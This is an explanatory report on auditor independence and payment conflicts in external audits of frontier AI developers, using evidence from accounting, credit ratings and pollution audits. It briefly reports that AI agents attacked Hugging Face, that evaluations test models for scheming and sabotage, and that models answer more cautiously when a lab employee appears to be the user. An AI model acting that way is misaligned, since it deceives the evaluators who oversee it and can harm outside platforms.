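# Auditor independence and reporting standards for external audits of AI systems

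## What is an external audit of an AI developer, and what makes an auditor independent?

In an external audit, a body outside a company examines the company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, for people who must rely on the result. In a financial audit, for example, outside accountants check a company's published figures against accounting rules, which helps investors who will never see the ledgers decide how much to trust those figures. A similar practice is developing for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies make safety claims, for instance that a model could not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, or that staff would notice if a model worked against its developer's intentions. Customers, regulators and the public have good reason to want someone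 other than the developer to check these claims.

### Auditee, auditor and the people who rely on the report

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for such checks. When they examine something other than past accounts, they follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) that distinguishes three parties. The responsible party answers for whatever is being examined, the practitioner gathers evidence and states a conclusion, and the intended users are the people whose confidence that conclusion should affect. In an AI audit, the responsible party is the developer (the auditee), the practitioner is the auditor, and the intended users are customers, insurers, investors, regulators and people who have never used the product.

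There is no audit without that last group. An expert who studies a company and reports only to its managers is a consultant, and consulting falls outside the standard. Some work described as independent assessment is close to consulting. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors" with access to some of its internal systems. One of them, the AI research company Goodfire, will analyse models during training to help debug them and improve their alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. This makes the work harder to call an audit, though it may be very useful.

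*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the detail readers would need to judge an AI developer for themselves is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret. A full account of how a safeguard works helps people who want to break it, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make weapons. Some models never leave the company that built them, so an outsider who tests only public products learns little about them. An auditor can see the confidential material and publish a conclusion, but readers cannot check the evidence and must trust the auditor.

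The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done some of the existing work closest to an external audit. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the support for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other evidence that had emerged since the model's release persuaded it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's next report, using a private version of it and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of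 catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR judged whether a claim was true separately from how well Anthropic had supported it, which is a large part of an auditor's job.

### Evaluations, red teams, certificates and investigations

Journalists and companies use "audit" for several kinds of work with different aims. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, "evaluation" to mean measuring the properties of a model or an organisation, and "assessment" to mean anything that involves either. They define an audit as a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines a company's records, activities, technology and claims in order to give others assurance.

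A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists one from July 2026, in which Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) and compared it with recent OpenAI models. Such a test produces evidence about a model. A wider examination is needed to establish whether the company's monitoring works or whether its managers act on bad results.

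The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as a structured effort to get round a model's safeguards with techniques that a malicious person might use. A successful attempt proves that the safeguards have a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because a more skilled team might still succeed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies as a whole, using an embedded red-teaming exercise as one source among several, alongside METR's own model evaluations and non-public information from the companies.

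Certification is a pass-or-fail judgement of whether an organisation or product meets a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company can be certified against it without anyone having tested its latest model for deception. Commercial assessors sell this kind of service. Avani Desai, who wrote the Fortune opinion piece *Schellman CEO* (2026), has a stake in how the market develops because she heads Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that provides accredited AI assurance.

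An incident investigation can explain how a particular failure happened, but it gives no general opinion on whether the company's safety claims are sound. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

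### How sure the auditor is

Auditors state a conclusion with a given level of assurance; they do not certify that the information is true. ISAE 3000 sets out two levels, and both depend on engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives the wrong conclusion about information that is materially misstated.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the developer's statement about its safeguards is correct in all material respects. This provides high but not absolute confidence. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. Because a practitioner could truthfully say this after checking very little, the standard requires the work to raise users'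 confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". A practitioner who cannot obtain the planned level of assurance must qualify the conclusion or, if that would not be enough, decline to give one or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels, which ties confidence to access.

It is unclear whether anyone could give reasonable assurance about how a frontier model behaves. Accountants assume that more work lowers the risk of error. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to know whether test results tell us much about behavior outside the test settings. Models may also behave differently depending on who appears to be testing them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier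 AI development?*, by Jacek Krywko, describes an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce varied the user's identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Mallen thinks some findings are solid, including evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Claims about a company's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it says it ran, seem much closer to what auditors already know how to check.

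### Independence of mind and in appearance

An auditor's conclusion is useful to outsiders only if the auditee did not shape it. The fullest rules on this are in the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics, which the professional body ACCA reproduces in its handbook. The code has two requirements. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, is a state of mind that lets the auditor reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

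The second requirement exists because nobody can directly check whether an auditor meets the first. An auditor with close ties to a company may be fair-minded, but the people relying on the report cannot tell, and they are entitled to judge by the ties. The imaginary third party need not be an accountant, but is assumed to know all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know, so hiding a tie does not help an auditor meet the second requirement.

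Under the code, accountants look for threats to their independence and judge whether each is at an acceptable level. If a threat is not, they remove the circumstance that creates it, apply a safeguard, or turn down the job. Calling a circumstance a threat does not mean that anyone is biased. The threats fall into five categories, and AI evaluation already has an example or near-example of each.

A *self-interest threat* arises when a financial or other interest could influence the auditor's judgement. An evaluator can depend on access to AI systems much as an accounting firm depends on fees. METR, for example, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but NPR reports that it has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with non-public models and uses computing power for free.

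A *self-review threat* arises when auditors must judge their own earlier work. Goodfire would face this threat if it helped OpenAI improve a model's alignment and later had to report publicly on whether that model was well aligned. The threat could also arise from what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outside experts design tests for a developer that lacks the expertise or staff. Such help is sensible, but the same experts should not later confirm that the developer tested properly.

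An *advocacy threat* is the risk that an auditor will promote a client's position to the point of losing objectivity. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. Accenture already had an arrangement to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in business. One part of the firm therefore has a reason to tell customers that Anthropic's products are good while another examines whether they are safe. This also creates a self-interest threat, and under the code one circumstance can create several threats. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

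The *familiarity threat* comes from a long or close relationship, which can make an auditor too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks, and end up having to criticise people who are almost friends. These relationships can also predate the work. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. The threat is hard to remove without losing access to people or relevant expertise. Chiodo says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people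 with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

An *intimidation threat* exists when actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. In OpenAI's embedded programme, for example, the company can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff. Even without an explicit threat, a team that needs OpenAI's approval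 for its next project may be more guarded in how it words its current findings.

### Who does this work now

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, which campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Much of the best-known work comes from specialist research groups. METR, which NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes as donation-funded, began by testing what models can do and has moved towards judging companies' own risk assessments. Apollo Research focuses on deception and scheming by AI models. Transluce, one of the four embedded assessors in OpenAI's programme, will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026.

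Commercial firms enter AI auditing from other fields: Accenture from consulting, Schellman from cybersecurity assessment, and Adelard from the safety of systems such as nuclear plants. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have each tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of developers about outside testing, OpenAI listed both government institutes and three private labs, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as testers of its o3 model. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and would prefer private auditors under public oversight.

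The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, promotes standards for such auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Neither body licenses auditors. Financial auditors need a licence, follow binding standards and can lose the right to practise, but AI auditing has no established profession of that kind. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in the full sense they describe did not yet exist. The accreditation scheme and the "auditor of auditors" in their paper are proposals. In November 2026, OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations.

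That absence affects independence. When accountants judge how serious a threat is, their code lets them consider outside monitoring, disciplinary procedures and a duty to report breaches. An AI evaluator that faces the same five threats has little of this, and must rely mostly on its own policies, its disclosures and the terms it can negotiate with the developer.

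## Does being paid by the audited company bias the auditor?

Fees are the most obvious source of a self-interest threat, and researchers have studied their effects for decades, though almost entirely outside AI. Under the usual auditee-pays arrangement, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, so the auditor has to report any bad news to its own customer.

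### When silence pays

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, gave the standard account of this problem in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), which treats audit quality as the chance that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Discovering a problem takes skill and effort, but whether the auditor reports it depends on what they would lose by doing so.

An auditor that already knows a client's books can do next year's audit for less than a newcomer could, and changing auditors is inconvenient for the client. The incumbent can therefore charge somewhat more than the work costs it. It loses this extra profit if the client leaves, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to change auditors.

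Suppose the auditor finds a serious error that the client refuses to correct. If the auditor reports it, the client leaves and takes with it a stream of future profit worth V today. If the auditor says nothing, it keeps V but runs a risk p that the error will come out, which would cost it L in lost clients, damages and penalties. An auditor that cares only about money will stay silent when

V > p × L

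Suppose a client brings an auditor $2 million of profit a year and would stay for five years if the auditor kept silent about a problem. At a discount rate of 10%, those five payments are worth about $7.6 million today. If exposure would cost the auditor $60 million, a 5% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $3 million, so the auditor is better off financially staying silent. At a 20% chance, the expected loss rises to $12 million, which is more than the client is worth. The break-even chance is just under 13%.

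These figures assume an immediate penalty. If the penalty comes after ten years, a $60 million loss is worth only about $23 million today, and a 20% chance of it has an expected cost of $4.6 million. Staying silent is then more profitable again, although the penalty and the chance of exposure haven't changed. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that credit rating agencies were in this position before the 2008 financial crash. The penalties for generous ratings were about a decade away and never threatened an agency's survival, while an agency that refused to give them would have lost market share immediately.

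DeAngelo focused on the auditor's size. A firm with many clients has more to lose from a scandal because its other clients may leave, so their business acts as a kind of bond for its good behaviour. If a firm had 40 clients like the one above and exposure drove away a fifth of the other 39, it would lose about $59 million, close to the figure in the example. A firm with four such clients would lose only about $4.5 million, less than the client in question is worth. On these numbers, the small firm would gain from silence even if it were certain to be caught.

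The argument is less reassuring about large firms because a partner's interests can differ from the firm's. A partner whose career depends on one big client may lose far more than the firm if that client leaves, and may have retired by the time anyone finds the error. The model also assumes that auditors know what they have found and choose whether to disclose it, so it doesn't cover auditors who never looked or who honestly saw nothing wrong.

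### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that incentives change what auditors report comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme there has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. A private auditor visited each plant in the experiment in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Under the scheme's rules, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

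Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that 10,000 to 15,000 would buy a report. These prices alone suggested that many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. In DeAngelo's terms, those auditors were failing at discovery as well as at reporting.

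The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them into a reformed scheme, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
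- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

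Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked plants that had stayed in the old scheme, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, while 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A reading in that range lets a plant pass without standing out. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of their readings.

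The reformed scheme cut these false passes by about 80%. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. But auditors now regularly reported plants as over the limit, which they had almost never done before.

Plants in the reformed scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old scheme. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old scheme account for part of the result, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants probably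 responded most because a bad audit result was more likely to have consequences for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

The experiment measures the effect of a package of reforms, so it does not prove that changing who pays the auditor is enough to make audits truthful. Every plant in the reformed scheme got random auditor assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and later accuracy pay as well. Duflo and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot separate the effects of these parts, and they had too few plants to test each one alone.

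They also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but no checks could keep the money and go on inventing readings, or pass some of it back to the plant. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, plants would still choose whom to hire, so auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient. Paying auditors from a central fund would not stop a plant from looking for a lenient one if it could still choose its auditor.

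Some evidence bears on individual parts of the reform, though none of it comes from random assignment. The pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed scheme drifted down during the first year, as one would expect if plants were cleaning up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation exactly when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors in the old scheme also became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their plants, although their clients were still paying them. Both findings concern checking and rewards for accuracy, so neither isolates the effect of who pays the auditor.

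In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the reformed scheme than at plants under the other. Since the same firms could measure pollution properly when they had reason to, it is hard to blame the bias on a few bad firms or to credit the reform with attracting better ones.

### Who pays and who can leave

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment, because one agency changed whom it charged while doing much the same work. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, for investors who might buy the borrower's bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers instead.

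Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the change, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

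Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose modestly, by about 20% of one rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. This saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, meaning those that probably brought in larger fees or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more to gain from a better rating.

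That unevenness is the most persuasive part of the study. S&P might have learned more about issuers once they became its customers, which could have changed its ratings without any bias, but it would be odd for better information to raise ratings only where the agency or the issuer had most to gain. The comparison shows that S&P's ratings moved towards Moody's, but it does not by itself show which agency's ratings had been more accurate.

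Later work also suggests that being paid by the rated company biases ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Credit ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that these ratings lean towards the positions of the investors who pay, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors watching. Removing the pressure to please whoever pays would not guarantee accurate ratings either, because an agency can still be bad at predicting defaults. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that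 issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but argues that critics are wrong to assume that removing this incentive would make ratings more accurate.

In both Gujarat and the bond market, customers have power partly because they can go elsewhere. Vehicle emissions tests in New York State allow a closer look at this effect. The state licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the study period. Garages cannot compete on price, so they compete on service, and most drivers want their cars to pass.

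Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 facilities between 2007 and 2010. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a facility's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that roughly one more in every hundred cars that ought to fail passes for each additional competitor.

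The study was observational, and areas with many garages differ from areas with few in other ways. But several checks support the explanation that garages were lenient to keep customers. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility, have no outside customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to fake a pass by clearing the car's stored fault codes. It was absent for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

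New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones, which fits the idea that they needed to win customers quickly. Where they had no competitors, they were stricter. This matters for any young audit market because entrants may bring fresh expertise but have the least secure income.

Garages could earn far more from servicing and repairs than from an $11 test, and drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $2,200 a year for service and repairs on one popular model. Someone who looked only at test fees would therefore have learned almost nothing about the strength of the conflict of interest.

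Competition need not have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by finding niches, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. Auditors could in principle compete for clients that want a strict audit, perhaps because it impresses lenders. Drivers seeking an emissions certificate have no such reason to want a strict test, since a lenient pass and an honest one are worth the same to them.

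Factory inspections allow a more direct comparison, because sometimes the factory pays for the audit and sometimes the brand it supplies does. Many Western brands use these audits to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of them and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the brand paid. Auditors also reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, and when the audit team had less experience or training.

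Payers were not assigned at random in this study either, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those that do not. But the study is useful because it examines payment alongside other influences. The repeat-visit result resembles the familiarity threat in accountants' ethics rules, and the training result concerns auditors' ability to find violations at all. If a factory's brand customers paid for the audit instead, they could still receive a poor one from an inexperienced team or from an auditor who has become friendly with the manager.

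### Bias without dishonesty

Most of the auditors described so far misreport knowingly, like the inspector who writes down a reading that nobody took. The psychologist Max Bazerman and several co-authors have argued that the larger problem in financial auditing is that honest auditors reach biased conclusions without noticing.

The argument in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) starts from a common finding that people who would benefit from a particular answer tend to accept evidence for it readily and look hard for faults in evidence against it. They sincerely believe that they have weighed both fairly. Accounting gives this tendency a lot of room, because many questions have no single right answer. An auditor may have to judge whether a customer will ever pay its debts, or how much a half-finished project is worth. An auditor who would like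 to agree with the client can usually find a respectable reason to do so.

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which volunteers read identical information about a company for sale, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. The seller's auditors valued the company more highly. The difference persisted when the researchers asked for the volunteers' own estimates of the true value and offered a reward for accuracy, which suggests that the volunteers had come to believe the figures that favored their clients. In another experiment, professional auditors were more likely to approve a company's accounting treatment when they imagined working for the company than for an outside investor.

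The participants in these exercises had imaginary clients, no colleague reviewing their files and no prospect of a lawsuit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real audits. But they also faced no threat to their income, and if an imaginary relationship shifts judgement, years of work with a real client could plausibly shift it more. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual version of this, in which an auditor makes one small allowance for a client and that allowance becomes the starting point for the next.

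Penalties should deter deliberate bias more effectively than unconscious bias. DeAngelo's auditor weighs a gain against a risk, so a larger penalty or a better chance of detection should make it more honest. An auditor who sincerely believes that a doubtful treatment is acceptable sees no such trade-off. The threat of punishment might make that person more careful in general, but it gives them no particular reason to doubt the conclusion that suits the client. Telling auditors to be objective has the same weakness, because they think they already are.

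Duflo and colleagues present their experiment partly as a test of whether better incentives can weaken the influence of an auditor's ties to a client. In Gujarat they clearly did, but the experiment is a weak test of unconscious bias. Random assignment and central payment loosened the ties at the same time as back-checks made lying riskier, so their effects are hard to separate. Much of the original misreporting also looks like deliberate fabrication, and someone else can check a pollution reading by measuring again the following week. Bazerman and his co-authors have a stronger case for unconscious bias in judgements that can't be checked this way.

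### Reputation as a restraint

Auditors can reply that their product is worthless if nobody believes it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a comparison of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, reports that defenders of rating agencies have made this argument. They say an agency depends so heavily on investors' continuing confidence that no single fee could be worth the risk of losing it. But the paper also notes that several studies, including the one on S&P's switch, have found that the business model affects ratings.

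Reputation gives auditors some reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's corrupt market. They also suggest that auditors have better reasons to do good work in concentrated markets, where a few firms have a great deal to lose. Arthur Andersen is the most famous example of an accounting firm punished for losing its reputation. Scholl recalls that clients abandoned it after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had audited. But the risk of losing its whole business had not prevented the poor audits.

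Reputation restrains an auditor only if bad work comes to light while it still matters and the people who find out care. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports critics' view that neither fear of losing their reputation nor fear of regulators has effectively deterred rating agencies, and cites the settlements that S&P and Moody's made with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities. Scholl adds a worry specific to AI. People buying a building want it to meet the fire code because they would suffer in a fire, but some buyers of AI products might welcome a lenient auditor because much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on others. An auditor could then have an excellent reputation among its customers because it is lenient.

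The best-known research on whether reputation outweighs money in financial auditing concerns non-audit services. Accounting firms have long sold tax advice and consulting to the companies they audit, and these services can be more profitable than the audit. When US regulators made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work, researchers could test whether these fees were linked to auditor bias. Two prominent studies published in 2002 reached opposite conclusions.

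Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor showed more signs of managing their reported earnings. Their profits were more likely to only just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, which are adjustments that depend on managers' estimates, such as how much to set aside for unpaid bills. This fits the idea that auditors with a valuable consulting relationship give managers more latitude.

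DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the consulting fees auditors earned from financially distressed companies and how often they issued going-concern opinions. An auditor must include this opinion in its report when it has substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year. Clients dread these opinions, which can frighten off lenders, so auditors who earned more consulting fees should have issued fewer of them if the fees made auditors lenient. The researchers suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the benefit of pleasing a client.

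DeAngelo's argument helps reconcile the two findings by explaining why fees might affect some of an auditor's judgments more than others. If a distressed company fails soon after a clean report, the failure exposes the auditor quickly and publicly, and the auditor is an obvious target for investors who lost money. Both the chance of exposure and the potential loss are high. A generous estimate of unpaid bills, however, may never attract attention, and many experts could defend it. Bazerman's account leads to much the same prediction, because an estimate leaves more room for self-deception than the question of whether a company is about to run out of money.

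That reconciliation is an interpretation, and the studies could differ for more ordinary reasons. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be growing fast or reorganising, and either could produce unusual accruals even if the auditor was not lenient. Finding no significant link also doesn't show that none exists, especially when the warnings are rare and the companies in question are a small part of the market.

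The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has since removed much of the temptation in the US by severely restricting the other services that auditors may sell to audit clients. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged that, so far, this part of the system seemed to be working. Rating agencies continued to sell other services, and in 2015 Moody's reported $1.2 billion of revenue from them, compared with $2.3 billion related to ratings.

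### How large the bias is, and when it appears

No study described here changed only the payer, and did so at random. S&P's switch comes closest. Its average effect was a fifth of a rating category, but S&P was an established agency with a reputation to protect, and a rival rated the same bonds. The false readings in Gujarat were far more serious, but plants there could choose among dozens of audit firms, fees did not cover the cost of the work, and the regulator hardly read the reports. The two cases show what payment by the auditee can do in reasonably good conditions and in very bad ones, and it would be a mistake to apply either figure to a new market.

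Bias is also hard to see in averages when it is concentrated in certain cases. S&P and New York's garages favoured customers who could leave, on questions where a favour was easy to give, but S&P did not inflate all its ratings and the garages did not pass every car. A compromised auditor would therefore probably be accurate on most points and lenient on the few that matter most to the client, so a good general record is weak evidence of accuracy on those few.

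Many safety claims by AI developers resemble the cases in these comparisons where bias is more likely. Whether a model's risk is "very low" is a judgement, more like an accounting estimate than a pollution reading. Since outsiders usually cannot repeat the auditor's work, an overconfident conclusion may go unnoticed for years, or until an accident. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on auditees. Gujarat's experience suggests that such models will work better if somebody also checks the auditors and if companies cannot choose auditors for their leniency.

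In the meantime, readers of an audit can allow for the conflict of interest, and the Gujarat figures give an idea of how much it might matter. Under the old scheme, about 56% of back-check readings met the legal limit, while auditors reported about 84% as meeting it. Even if auditors passed every reading that deserved to pass, at most two in three of their passes were true. The same calculation for the reformed scheme gives at most about nine in ten. Under either scheme, the regulator had good reason to believe a failing report, because an auditor whom the plant had hired and paid had little to gain by inventing a violation.

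## How dependent are today's AI evaluators on the companies they assess?

An evaluator that charges no fee can still depend on the company it assesses for computing power, permission to study unreleased models, or goodwill in another line of business. Most public knowledge of these ties comes from journalists and the evaluators' own disclosures, so comparisons are unfair to evaluators that disclose more. METR has disclosed more than most and so appears in more of the examples below, but evaluators that have disclosed less may have the same ties.

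### Fees

METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. Its rule on employees used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described METR as open to gifts from individual employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

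METR is funded mainly by donations. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may spread their commitments over several years, but METR clearly doesn't need developers' fees to survive. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

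Other evaluators do take developers' money. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Its investors will expect a return, so it needs paying customers, though these could be businesses that buy AI as well as developers that sell it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets most of its funding from grants and donations. Epoch AI's *Support us* says the organisation also has contracts with large AI companies, including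 Google.

Epoch was also late to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch published it in November 2024 but did not disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was involved.

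Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results.

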